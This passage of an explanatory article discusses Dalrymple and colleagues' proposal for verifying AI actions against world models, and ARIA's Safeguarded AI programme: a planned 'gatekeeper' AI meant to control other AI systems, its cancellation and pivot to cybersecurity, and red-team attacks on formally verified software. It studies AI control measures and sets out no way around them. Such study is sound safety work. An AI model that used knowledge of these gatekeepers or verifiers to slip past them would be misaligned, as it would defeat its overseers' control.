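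Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out the complicated plans in the most worrying scenarios, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But this shows at most that the AI can predict the world well. People would still have to build a similarly accurate model that they could understand and verify. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but it doesn't answer the worry that the verifier would approve too little to be useful.

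A better reply may be that the AI can adapt to the verifier. A verifier that could accept only one in twenty of the programs people normally write would still be useful if the AI learned to write programs it could accept, each with its own proof. This is most practical where the rules of the environment are already written down, as they largely are in software.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has put £59 million into developing these ideas. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use world models and proofs to control what other AI systems could do in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only with a gatekeeper controlling it.

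In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million competition to develop the specialized machine learning for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme would instead expand its tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and he suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration.

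In 2026, ARIA announced on the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, that it would concentrate on cybersecurity and would not hold the planned second round of funding for physical systems such as supply chains. It said that events had disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. That year, Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser.

In the new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers to be less likely than before and aims to make society more resilient instead. The £18 million went to the tools. None of these documents cites the difficulty of modelling the world as a reason for the change, but the programme has moved to an area where that difficulty is smaller.

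The long-term plans still include imprecise models. Ammann wants formal verification to extend from deterministic models to probabilistic ones, and then to imprecise probabilistic ones. The modelling language should be able to express both Bayesian uncertainty, which assigns probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, for which no single probability distribution is justified. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams are to develop ways to "soundly over approximate" a wide range of application domains. As of September 2026, Kosoy's project on learning theory had closed, while Staton's on probability was still active.

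The thesis suggests that the aim of verifying scientific models, such as those of climate and epidemics, may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". Nobody can prove that a climate model is correct, but software might show that its parts do not contradict one another or the available evidence. That would catch some mistakes, but not a false assumption that all the parts share.

The current funding call is more modest. On its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA asks teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its key properties, and to state the assumptions and the kinds of attack that the proofs cover. A separate team will then attack each system, which could expose a false assumption in the proof. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team.
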